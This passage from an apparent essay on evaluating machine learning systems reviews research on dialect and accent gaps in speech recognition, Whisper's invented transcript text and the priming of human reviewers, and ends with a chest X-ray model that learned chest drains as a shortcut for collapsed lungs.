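| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 2014, digital | 18% | not coded |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 2017, digital | 15% | not coded |

The Rochester speakers used few dialect features, and the recognisers made few errors on their speech. Black men had a higher dialect density than Black women (0.13 compared with 0.096), which fits the men's higher error rate. Only 13 speakers came from Rochester, too few to say much about the city, but the result suggests that the recognisers were failing on a way of speaking that not all Black speakers share.

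Two other trained sociolinguists each recoded ten snippets, and their density scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74. The coding took little work relative to what it explained, since the 150 snippets averaged 47 words each, or about 7,000 words in total.

### What the linguists contributed

Six of the study's ten authors worked in linguistics departments, but much of the analysis needed no linguistics. Once each recording has a label for the speaker's race, any programmer can calculate the two groups' word error rates and subtract one from the other. The matching, the vocabulary check and the comparison of identical phrases were also ordinary statistics. Companies may be able to go further and search for the groups that get poor results. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, by Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon, describes an approach that first identifies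 such groups of speakers and then tries to improve the recogniser for them.

Linguists were more important before and after the calculation than during it. The test data existed because sociolinguists had recorded long interviews with people speaking their own dialects, and experts had transcribed them. Data from a company's own products may be a poor substitute. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive*, found that African American users change how they speak to get better results from a recogniser, so the product's logs may contain fewer errors than their normal speech would have caused.

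Once the gap was known, the linguists could explain why it varied from place to place. This required hearing the dialect features and knowing which ones to count. People with this training have done only a small part of the published research. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers on fairness in speech recognition for African American English and similar varieties, and classifies 31 as machine learning or language processing, 11 as human-computer interaction and 2 as linguistics. Each paper got only one label, so the count misses linguists who worked in mixed teams.

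### Could the recordings explain the gap?

A recogniser also makes more errors on poor recordings, and the recordings of Black and white speakers in the 2020 study came from different collections. If dialect and recording quality both vary with where an interview was made, a comparison between places mixes their effects. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) call this "confounding by provenance" in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, and attribute the errors on African American English to both dialect and recording quality.

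The objection weakens the 2020 study's best evidence, the comparison of identical phrases. Using identical phrases rules out differences in wording, but the speakers still said them into different microphones in different rooms. Princeville had the highest dialect density and the most errors, but it was also the only place recorded on cassette. The study also can't fully separate race from region, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the East.

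Interviewers recorded the Washington and Rochester speakers in the same year on digital equipment. The Washington speakers had nearly twice the dialect density of the Rochester speakers, and their median error rate was 31%, compared with 20% in Rochester. Cassette recording can't explain that difference, though other details of the recordings might.

Linguists at the University of Washington made a stronger check possible by recording several ethnic groups in one region, the Pacific Northwest, under the same conditions. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 tests of recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. The tests used recordings of 16 people from this collection, four from each of four groups, reading words aloud in a fixed sentence. The average WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers,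 21% for Yakama speakers (a Native American people) and 23% for Mexican American speakers.

A racial gap remained when the region, the recording conditions and the sentence were the same. It was 5 percentage points instead of the original 16, and IBM's system had no gap between Black and white speakers. Better control of the recordings may explain part of the drop, but the task was also different. People reading a word list tend to speak carefully and cannot use dialect grammar. With four speakers per group, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

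### Which sounds cause errors

If pronunciation causes the errors, a phonetician should be able to identify the sounds responsible. *Uneven success* (Wassink, 2021) describes an attempt to do this with 16 speakers from the same region and Microsoft's recogniser. Wassink's team listened to the recordings, found the errors by hand, and wrote down the sound the speaker had intended and the sound the recogniser had apparently identified instead. For example, the recogniser transcribed "paced" as "pace", where the speaker simplified the final consonants, and "medicine" as "Madison".

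The team counted 1.6 sound errors per 100 words for white speakers, 3.6 for Black speakers, 6.3 for Yakama speakers and 6.6 for Mexican American speakers. Only the Yakama and Mexican American groups differed significantly from the white group. Comparing only Black and white speakers would have missed both of these larger gaps. The team found them because it already had recordings from its research on the region's dialects, including Yakama English.

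Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) report in *Uneven success* that the dialect sounds they tracked accounted for 20% of the recogniser's errors. Developers could act on these errors because their causes are known. The other errors included some unrelated to dialect, such as misspelt proper names and stumbles in speech.

Scott and colleagues then looked for eleven such sound features in their word lists. They named vowels, particularly for speakers who pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, as a main reason for the gap. Their counts are too small to support this, so the study is better evidence for the gap than for this explanation. In Apple's transcripts, 6 of the 1,854 errors for Black speakers overlapped with the "cot"/"caught" distinction, compared with 5 of 1,218 for white speakers, a slightly larger share.

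### The habitual "be"

A linguist's hypothesis can also show that an explanation based on averages is incomplete. In African American English, "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. Linguists call this the habitual "be". It sounds the same as the "be" in "I'll be in my office", so a recogniser with a good acoustic model and a language model trained on standard English might still get it wrong.

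In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) tested this prediction on CORAAL. They classified each "be" by hand and found 376 habitual cases and 2,974 others. They then ran the recordings through Google's recogniser and DeepSpeech, an open-source system.

| System and input | Correct on other "be" | Correct on habitual "be" |
|---|---|---|
| Google, single utterance | 71.6% | 32.7% |
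| Google, speaker's whole turn | 76.9% | 28.5% |
| DeepSpeech, single utterance | 39.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSpeech, speaker's whole turn | 49.3% | 14.9% |

The gap remained after Martin and Tang accounted for differences between speakers, background noise, speaking speed and the amount of surrounding speech. Poor recordings are an unlikely explanation, because noise had no consistent effect and both kinds of "be" come from the same collection, often from the same people.

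Giving Google's system the speaker's whole turn improved its results on the ordinary "be", but its accuracy on the habitual "be" fell by about four points. With 376 cases, that drop could be chance. It is also what one would expect if the extra context made the system more likely to choose a standard English reading.

Words near a habitual "be" were also misrecognized more often. In single utterances, Google's word error rate for the words before it was 55%, compared with 37% before other kinds of "be". One wrong word can make the language model more likely to choose other wrong words nearby, which Martin and Tang call a domino effect.

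These results are consistent with the finding that pronunciation causes most of the average gap, because the grammatical features are rare. The 150 snippets the linguist coded had an average of 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features. A 47-word snippet has about 16 errors at a WER of 35% and about 9 at 19%, a difference of seven or eight. If grammar caused all of these extra errors, each grammatical feature would have to cause about 15. Even so, missing the habitual "be" two times out of three is a systematic failure, and it did not show up in the overall WER or the average perplexity.

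### Missing verbs and simplified consonants

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) measured how much a single feature harms speech recognition. It compared a feature of grammar, the missing "is" or "are", with a feature of pronunciation, the simplified consonant cluster that turns "test" into "tes'". It tested five freely available recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 CORAAL speakers.

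In utterances without consonant clusters, WER was higher for all five systems when speakers left out "is" or "are", by 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points. Simplifying a consonant cluster mainly affected the word it was in. All five systems were less likely to transcribe that word exactly, but the WER of the whole utterance rose by at most 3.2 points. For four of the systems, that increase disappeared when each utterance was counted only once.

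Mojarad and Tang wanted to know whether a missing verb and a simplified consonant cluster make each other's effect on speech recognition worse. Suppose that a missing verb alone adds 12 points to the word error rate and a simplified cluster alone adds 2. If the effects just add up, having both in an utterance will add 14 points. If they compound, the increase will be larger, because an error on one feature removes context that the recogniser needs for the other.

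The effects were roughly additive. In all five systems the estimated combined effect was 1 to 3 points smaller than the sum, though the uncertainty ranges allow anything from 8 points smaller to 4 points larger. This is probably because a simplified cluster changes the sound of a word that is still there, while a missing verb changes the sequence of words. The cluster's effect on WER was also so small that adding and compounding would give almost the same total, so the test on whole utterances couldn't easily distinguish them. A more sensitive test on the individual words with clusters found no compounding either. Evaluators can therefore test the features one at a time instead of in every combination.

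Both measurements have weaknesses. An alignment program decided which clusters were simplified. Two people who checked a sample of 2,714 clusters agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the program agreed with one of them in 64% of cases and with the other in 41%. Wrong labels make the two groups look more alike, so the true effect of simplified clusters may be larger than the measured one. Utterances that omit the verb and utterances that include it came disproportionately from different parts of CORAAL, whose recordings date from 1966 to 2019. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that recording conditions may explain part of the missing verb's effect.

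WER also depends on how the reference transcripts were written. CORAAL's transcribers write "test" even if the speaker said "tes'", but they don't add a verb that the speaker left out. A recogniser is therefore marked wrong if it prints "tes", which is what the speaker said, and also if it prints "he's a pastor" for "he a pastor". The right transcript depends on its purpose, which WER doesn't take into account. A user dictating a letter might prefer "he's a pastor", but a court would need the exact words.

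### Do larger systems close the gap?

Mojarad and Tang's five recognisers include two pairs that test, on a small scale, whether more data or a larger model removes these failures.

| System | Size or training data | Overall WER | Added by a missing verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, small | 250 hours | 56.4% | 9.7 points |
| Kaldi, large | 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 95 million parameters | 47.9% | 11.1 points |
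| wav2vec 2.0, large | 317 million parameters | 42.1% | 13.0 points |
| Whisper, tiny | 680,000 hours | 28.5% | 11.7 points |

Training the Kaldi system on ten times the data lowered its WER by only 1.1 points. If the system had followed the illustrative curve for Kinyarwanda, its WER would have fallen to about 39%. The extra hours came from the same audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos as the first 250, and may have contained little African American English. The larger wav2vec model improved more, by 5.8 points. The measured effect of a missing verb was bigger in the larger version of both systems, although the researchers didn't test whether that increase could be due to chance. The effect of simplified clusters didn't shrink consistently.

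OpenAI's Whisper is the best evidence that larger and more varied training data reduces errors. The version in the study has only 39 million parameters, fewer than either wav2vec model, but it was trained on a vast and varied collection of internet audio and made by far the fewest errors. But a missing verb raised its error rate about as much as it raised the other models'. The study didn't include larger versions of Whisper or newer recognisers built around large language models, which might do better.

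In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked at a longer period and a wider range of accents. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. One dataset covers regional accents in Britain and Ireland, and the others mainly compare people who speak English as a second language with speakers of mainstream US English. For each dataset, they calculated the gap between the WER for the standard accent and the WER for the accent with the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish compared with southern English speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese compared with US speakers.

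The gap narrowed significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. One was the British and Irish set, where the gap widened again with the most recent releases and ended at about its average for the whole period. On the other, even the system that did best on Vietnamese accents had a gap of 10 points.

The 16 systems behind this result come from different laboratories with different aims, so their order of release is not a measure of scale. The largest setback, an increase of 65 points in the WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, came with a Meta system designed to cover more than a thousand languages. But anyone using OpenAI's earlier Whisper could have kept using it. The study shows that a newer recogniser may well be worse for a particular accent, but finding out whether the best available recogniser is improving would require tracking the lowest error rate reached so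 far.

Choosing the worst accent in each dataset also tends to exaggerate the gap. One collection has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five per language, so a few people who are hard to understand can make their accent rank as the worst. This affects the size of the gap more than its trend, because the researchers followed the same accent through all 16 systems. But the trend is also uncertain, because with only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate improvement could go undetected. Four of the eight datasets are also parts of the same collection, and in another, the only recording of the standard accent is of one of the researchers.

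The study therefore can't rule out slow progress, but it does show that large gaps still existed in 2025. When a newer system did worse than an older one, performance usually fell more for the minority accent. This difference was significant on six of the eight datasets.

Metzger and colleagues think that developers' own tests are part of the reason. The technical reports on these systems describe 61 evaluations, 12 of which used a dataset that takes some account of accents. The count seems to leave out OpenAI's test of Whisper on CORAAL, which would make it 13. A developer who tests mostly on mainstream US English will notice if a new version gets worse at it, but may not notice if the version gets worse at another accent. NVIDIA's Canary model, a top performer on the Open ASR Leaderboard with a WER of about 5%, turned a Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" into "turn me a say". A 2022 version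 of Whisper had transcribed it correctly.

Data from the affected speakers can help more directly. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates tutors from automatic transcripts of their speech. In human transcripts, Black tutors showed higher-quality teaching talk than white tutors, but this advantage was no longer evident in the automatic transcripts. Further training on Black speech reduced the recogniser's bias and its effect on the ratings, but didn't eliminate either.

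## Transcripts that read well but are wrong

Some recognition errors are easy to spot. "Turn me a say" is not English, so a reader will suspect a mistake without hearing the recording. Other errors produce an ordinary English sentence that the speaker never said. Recognisers make many errors of this kind because of how they choose words.

### Why the errors are fluent

IBM's formula combined an acoustic model with a language model, and it relied heavily on the language model. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* (2013) describes an experiment in which Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen changed only the language model. The test sentences came from a newspaper and used a vocabulary of about 5,000 words.

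| Language model | Perplexity | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,987 | 69.2% |
| Frequency of single words | 742 | 32.8% |
| Pairs of words | 110 | 7.4% |
| Trigrams | 58 | 5.1% |

Without a language model, the recogniser got about two words in three wrong. Most of the words it got right with the trigram model therefore depended on statistics about what people write.

Newer recognisers use a single neural network, so nobody can remove the language model to see what is left. But the network still learns which words usually follow which, and when the sound is faint or ambiguous it tends to produce a likely phrase. Harrington and colleagues describe a speaker who broke off twice, saying "I don't know- pop culture is-". The transcript reads "I don't know what pop culture is", which is more fluent but changes the meaning.

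WER counts that extra "what" as one error, just as it did with the harmless and harmful changes to "I was at home". It also counts "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins" as one error, although most readers will work out what the speaker meant.

### Passages that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes output whole sentences that are not in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues looked for hallucinations in transcripts that OpenAI's Whisper produced in spring 2023. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews recorded mostly at university hospitals. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes speaking harder. The collection also includes people without aphasia who answered the same questions, and it has human transcripts.

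The team cut the interviews into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran them through Whisper twice, a few days or weeks apart. Invented text tended to change between runs, while the transcription of real speech stayed much the same. A program flagged segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers read those segments. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added an instruction to "combine the softened butter" in a mixing bowl, and in May one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

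The search found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. These segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text over the two runs, about 1.2% of all transcripts. The true rate was probably higher, because the program skipped any invented text that was the same in both runs.

The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. Another 8% had text that suggested a false source, such as a web address or "Thank you for watching!" Some transcripts fell into more than one category. The harm varies a great deal. Few readers would believe that someone retelling Cinderella had thanked her viewers, but a made-up illness in a medical record could easily pass for fact.

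An average word error rate (WER) can hide these failures. If an invented passage is about as long as the real speech in its segment, invented passages in 1.2% of transcripts add about 1.2 percentage points to the WER, the same as one extra misheard word in every 83.

Inventions occurred in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were responsible, since 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Within each group, however, the segments with inventions had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% compared with 15.4% for the others). The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of several factors. By its estimate, going from 15% to 41% silence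 multiplies the odds of an invention by

$$e^{0.951 \times (0.41 - 0.15)} \approx 1.28$$

Fifteen more words of speech multiply the odds by *e*^(0.056 × 15), or about 2.3. Pauses made inventions more likely but don't explain most of them.

Recognising these errors took no training in linguistics, because anyone with the human transcript can see that the egg wash doesn't belong. The specialists contributed the recordings. Aphasia has an estimated incidence of 0.06%, so a random sample of a thousand speakers might well include nobody who has it. More than a dozen engineers, developers and academic researchers who used Whisper in their work also described invented text, in interviews for an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024).

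### Later models and a remedy that caused another failure

OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. When the researchers reran the 187 segments that December, Whisper still invented text for 12 of them, or 6%. Chance can't explain much of this improvement, because the same segments had failed in 312 of 374 runs, or 83%, in the spring.

The team also ran the 187 segments through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the team had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them, which favoured the competitors. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports the same problem in three newer recognisers from other developers. Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, while a model trained to account for uncertainty in the signal did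 so for 4.5%.

Much of the later research uses recordings without speech, which are easy to score because the correct transcript is empty and any text is an error. WER can't be used here because it would require dividing by zero. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, compiled a list of the phrases that Whisper most often writes for such recordings, so that a program can find and delete them. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of their recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

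Other researchers have changed the model itself. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80%, with no loss of accuracy on speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper's internal activity differs measurably when it is about to invent text. By adjusting that activity, the researchers cut large-v3's hallucination rate on their own test set from 87% to 27%. None of this work required a linguist, because engineers can measure a failure and work on it with programs once somebody has described it this clearly.

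A common remedy is to put a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser. The detector is a small program that decides which parts of a recording contain speech and can remove the rest. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes dictation software, tried two such detectors with Whisper large-v3.

| Detector removing silence | Silent clips with text | WER, quiet English | WER, whispered English |
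|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 8.3% | 10.1% |
| Silero | 0 of 10 | 8.0% | 51.4% |
| TEN | 2 of 10 | 7.2% | 10.7% |

Silero removed all the invented text, and the error rate on normal speech stayed about the same. But it also classified most whispering as silence, so Whisper never received those words. A developer who tested only silence and normal speech would have missed this failure. The whispered test had only 16 clips from one reader, but Silero also raised the word error rate on whispered speech from 11.5% to 38.3% in a collection with 107 speakers.

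### 1,341 errors read by hand

Invented text may now be rare in transcripts of ordinary conversation, at least when the recogniser is designed to avoid it. Harrington and colleagues tested one such recogniser, a variant of Whisper called CrisperWhisper, on 13 British men aged 19 to 29. The men were from Bradford and Leicester, and nine had Punjabi family backgrounds. Each recording was about five minutes of one man's side of a conversation, made in a quiet room with a microphone worn at the neck. The researchers found 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the transcripts' content. Only one resembled invented text, a fifteen-word utterance that the system transcribed twice.

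About 59% of the errors (some 790) were substitutions, 37% were missing words and 4% were extra words. The researchers counted a mishearing that covered several words as one error, whereas a standard WER calculation would have counted "summer's" becoming "some of us", for example, as one substitution and two insertions.

They then judged by hand whether each substitution kept the original meaning, whether it made sense in context, and how much it sounded like what the speaker had said.

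| Speaker | Transcript | Keeps the meaning | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| …haven't we? | …don't we? | yes | yes |
| You support Leicester | You sport less time | no | no |
| When's he coming? | When did you come in? | no | yes |
| I did look at that | I didn't look at that | no | yes |

About 700 of the substitutions (88.5%) lost the original meaning. More than half of these made no sense in context, so an attentive reader would have had a reason to check the recording. The most worrying substitutions, 26.5% of the total, made sense and sounded like the original but meant something else. There were about 210 of these in 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three a minute.

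The rate was lower for a typical speaker. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, report results for each man in the same recordings. One man, whom they call Matthew, accounts for almost 400 of the errors, about 30% of the total. His WER was 32%, while nine of the others had WERs between 6% and 8.5%. The 88.5% also includes slight changes, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that", and it covers only substitutions. The researchers did not systematically judge the effect of missing words, although in one place eleven seconds of speech were missing.

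Even the best transcript, with 34 errors, had two wrong place names. Across the recordings the system got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, so a tester who tried each name once could easily have concluded that the system transcribed both reliably. In 17 places it replaced one pronoun with another in an otherwise correct passage, as when "both of us" became "both of you".

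There were also 69 passages that the researchers could not make out, despite repeated listening. CrisperWhisper wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. The researchers left all 69 out of their error count because they had no correct text to compare with. A careful human transcriber would have marked these passages as unintelligible, but nothing in CrisperWhisper's transcript shows a reader which words are guesses.

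Wormald and Harrington found that hesitation alone did not explain why some men's transcripts were so much worse than others. The man who hesitated the most had an average number of errors, because his hesitations were mostly "uh" and "um", which CrisperWhisper transcribed correctly 93% of the time. It transcribed only 30% to 56% of repeated or broken-off words correctly. Matthew produced many of these, and he also spoke fast, with relaxed articulation and his tongue unusually far forward.

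This explanation of Matthew's transcript is plausible, but with 13 speakers and several features to choose from, some combination will nearly always set the worst speaker apart. The researchers say that the features help explain the error counts but don't reliably predict them. Testing the explanation would mean finding new speakers with the same features and checking whether their transcripts are just as bad.

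### Why trained reviewers miss errors

Much of the hand classification required patience more than phonetic training, since any fluent speaker knows that "did" and "didn't" differ. That training should matter more for deciding what the speaker actually said. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output. All three researchers went through each transcript, yet they later found that the early rounds of review had missed several errors. They concluded that their extensive phonetic training had not necessarily protected them from such mistakes.

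They attribute this to priming, in which reading a word makes a listener more likely to hear it. Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2014), in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, showed people written text before playing them distorted speech. The speech seemed clearest when the text matched it, but text that shared only some of its sounds still made it seem clearer than completely different text did. A recogniser's typical error is this kind of partial match, so a reviewer who reads "When did you come in?" and then plays the recording will hear sounds that seem to confirm the transcript.

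*Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) measured the effect with a recording from a murder case. In 1994 David Bain, a New Zealander, phoned for help after finding his family dead. About thirteen years later, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing on the call. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that he was wrong, the court had the section removed, and the jury at the 2009 retrial found Bain not guilty.

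Fraser and Kinoshita played the section to 50 students, most of them from an introductory course in forensic linguistics. None of the students heard the phrase unprompted. When the researchers suggested it, about half said they could hear it, mostly with confidence. One group got this suggestion first and "I can't breathe" second. All but one of the students in that group who accepted the first suggestion changed their minds after the second.

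In an earlier experiment, Fraser made up the phrase "Adelaide bank account" and asked one group of listeners to find it in a murder-trial recording. Everyone in the group heard it or thought they did, according to the Research Hub for Language in Forensic Evidence's *Research report*. The phrase was not entirely arbitrary, because a quarter of the listeners had written "bank account" before she suggested anything.

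Both experiments used very unclear recordings, so listeners could hear little that would contradict a suggestion. The effect is probably weaker with clear speech, but reviewers still miss many errors. Harrington and colleagues describe a pilot study with good audio in which fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups of people corrected a machine transcript together and reduced its WER from 9.3% to 6.2%, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. They were trying to keep up with a video, so they may have missed some errors for lack of time.

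None of these studies compares experts with untrained reviewers on the same errors, so they can't show that training is useless. The experts in the Bain case did reject the false phrase. But training seems to help less if people read the machine's version first. Listeners can avoid this by writing their own transcript before they see the machine's, which takes four to ten times the length of the recording. Correcting the machine's text is quicker, but nobody counts the errors the corrector misses, so the 13 recordings may contain somewhat more than 1,341 errors.

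### What a program can classify

If people are slow and easily primed, having programs sort the errors would help. Mansoor and colleagues did this for eleven dictation systems, using a program that applies fixed rules to the same word-by-word comparison used to calculate word error rate (WER). For example, the program labels five or more missing words in a row as a "missing stretch" and text mostly in another language's letters as the "wrong writing system".

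These rules revealed large differences that WER had not shown. On quiet English, Zoom's system had a WER of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's system left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's left out 1%. Three other systems transcribed at least 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in the script used for Hindi. A program can apply such rules to any number of recordings, but people decided to test whispering and Urdu.

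The rules use only spelling and position, so the program can group a dangerous error with a trivial one. A wrong word of at least four letters is a "near-miss" if it differs from the right one by one or two letters, as "request" does from "requests". By the same rule, "hypotension" is a near-miss for "hypertension", though it means low blood pressure instead of high.

Capitalization wasn't enough to identify the names in a text. Only 156 of 327 words capitalized mid-sentence were names, so the researchers had a language model label them according to written instructions. Names matter to users, but errors in them hardly affect the average word error rate (WER). Deepgram's system wrote names correctly 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, and this added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

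The researchers scored most of the English results against the script that their reader had read aloud. The script existed before the recording, so what a listener heard couldn't bias it. But the reader didn't always follow the script, so the researchers also made a record of what the reader actually said. Wherever several recognisers agreed on a change to the script, a program proposed it and a listener accepted or rejected it. This saved work, but it could prime the listener, as a machine transcript can. The record would also usually miss any departure from the script that no recogniser picked up.

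*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026), which shares its main title with a separate study, tested eleven systems on 2,000 utterances in which speakers switched between English and Yoruba, a West African language. Two of the systems, Parakeet and Kimi-Audio, had word error rates of 66.1% and 66.2%. Kimi-Audio was significantly better on the first word after a switch of language, although both got almost every Yoruba word wrong.

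Okocha and Grant's program sorts errors by whether words are wrong, missing or extra, and flags outputs that repeat themselves or include the model's instructions. In ordinary speech recognisers, about 70% of the errors were wrong words. In Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model, 65% were extra words, a sign that it was generating text instead of transcribing. The program could detect this difference without human labels, but it could not distinguish a mistranscription from a fluent translation or paraphrase, since both appear as English words where the reference has Yoruba ones. Okocha and Grant chose 100 utterances for people to classify, and that work was still in progress when they published.

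More rules could close part of this gap. One suggestion is to use software that identifies the language of the output. Mansoor and colleagues already use a rule that counts a lost passage as translated if at least four English words replace it and enough of them are common words such as "the" and "of". That rule suits their recordings, which join a complete sentence in one language to a complete sentence in another.

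When speakers switch between Yoruba and English within a sentence, a recogniser can also turn Yoruba sounds into English words. Parakeet transcribed "mo love airports, but mo hate flying" as "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying". This is obviously garbled, but a program that counts English words couldn't distinguish a more fluent mistake of the same kind from a translation. Telling them apart requires knowing what the Yoruba means. A Yoruba speaker with no training in linguistics could do it, and perhaps so could a language model that is good enough at Yoruba, though most of the systems in this test clearly were not.

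### Scores based on meaning

Another option is to replace the word count with a score for meaning. SemDist and BERTScore both use a neural network to turn text into vectors, or lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. SemDist does this for whole sentences and BERTScore for individual words. If **a** is the vector for the reference and **b** the vector for the machine's transcript, their cosine similarity is

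$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It should treat "gonna" and "going to" as nearly the same, which would fix an annoying fault of WER. But it may miss negation. "I did look at that" and "I didn't look at that" share a topic and most of their words, so their vectors may be close even though one statement denies the other.

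Harrington and colleagues object that the scores are hard to interpret and that sentences a program rates as similar may not seem similar to people. They argue this without having calculated either score for the errors they studied. Their hand labels would make a good test, since a useful score should clearly separate the 88.5% of substitutions that lost the meaning from the rest.

Any errors in the reference transcript would still affect a passing score, and the score couldn't reflect what the transcript is for. Writing "I don't know that" instead of "I didn't know that" hardly matters in a chat about football, but in a police interview the case may depend on when the suspect knew something.

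## Chest X-ray models that detected the treatment instead of the disease

One unknown failure in medical imaging involved pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air getting between the lung and the chest wall. A small pneumothorax is so subtle on an X-ray that radiologists commonly miss it. Doctors usually treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube inserted through the chest wall to let the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray.

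*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs and 13 other conditions. The model was trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The labels recorded which X-rays showed a collapsed lung, but not which of those patients had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. Most did, and the model apparently learned to use the tube as a sign of the disease. A patient normally gets a drain only after a doctor has diagnosed the collapsed lung, so the drain is a shortcut, like the overlapping words that misled some copies of BERT.

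The researchers call the general problem hidden stratification. One label covers several kinds of case that aren't labelled separately in the data, and a model may do much worse on some of them than it does overall. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge.

### Scores with and without a drain

The model gives every X-ray a score, and whoever uses it has to pick a threshold above which it reports a collapsed lung. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real cases caught against the share of other X-rays that raise a false alarm, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is also the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it:

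$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-})$$

Here *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the two scores, and a tie counts as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that always scores the real case higher has an AUC of 1.

| X-rays with a collapsed lung | AUC | Missed, at a threshold with 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 6% |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 1% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 15% |

An AUC of 0.77 means the model put 23% of pairs in the wrong order, nearly four times the 6% for patients with drains. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflects the easier group.

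These figures are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same X-rays of other patients, the overall AUC should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. A share of about 60% with drains would fit 0.87 better. The inconsistency doesn't affect the gap between the two groups.

The patients who need the model are those without drains, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Patients with drains are already being treated and face little further risk from the condition. A hospital might buy such a model to catch cases its doctors had overlooked, but this one performed worst on those cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a regulator could easily have approved it on the overall score, because the test images were representative of patients with the condition.

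An AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, so the model must have picked up signs other than the treatment. Untreated collapsed lungs also tend to be smaller and harder to see, and the researchers accept that this may explain part of the gap. Collecting X-rays of patients who still have a drain but whose lung has re-expanded could separate the two explanations, because a model that relies on the drain should raise many false alarms on them.

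### Labels that experts choose in advance

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find hidden groups. In one, called schema completion, an expert lists the kinds of cases that should be scored separately and labels the test set accordingly.

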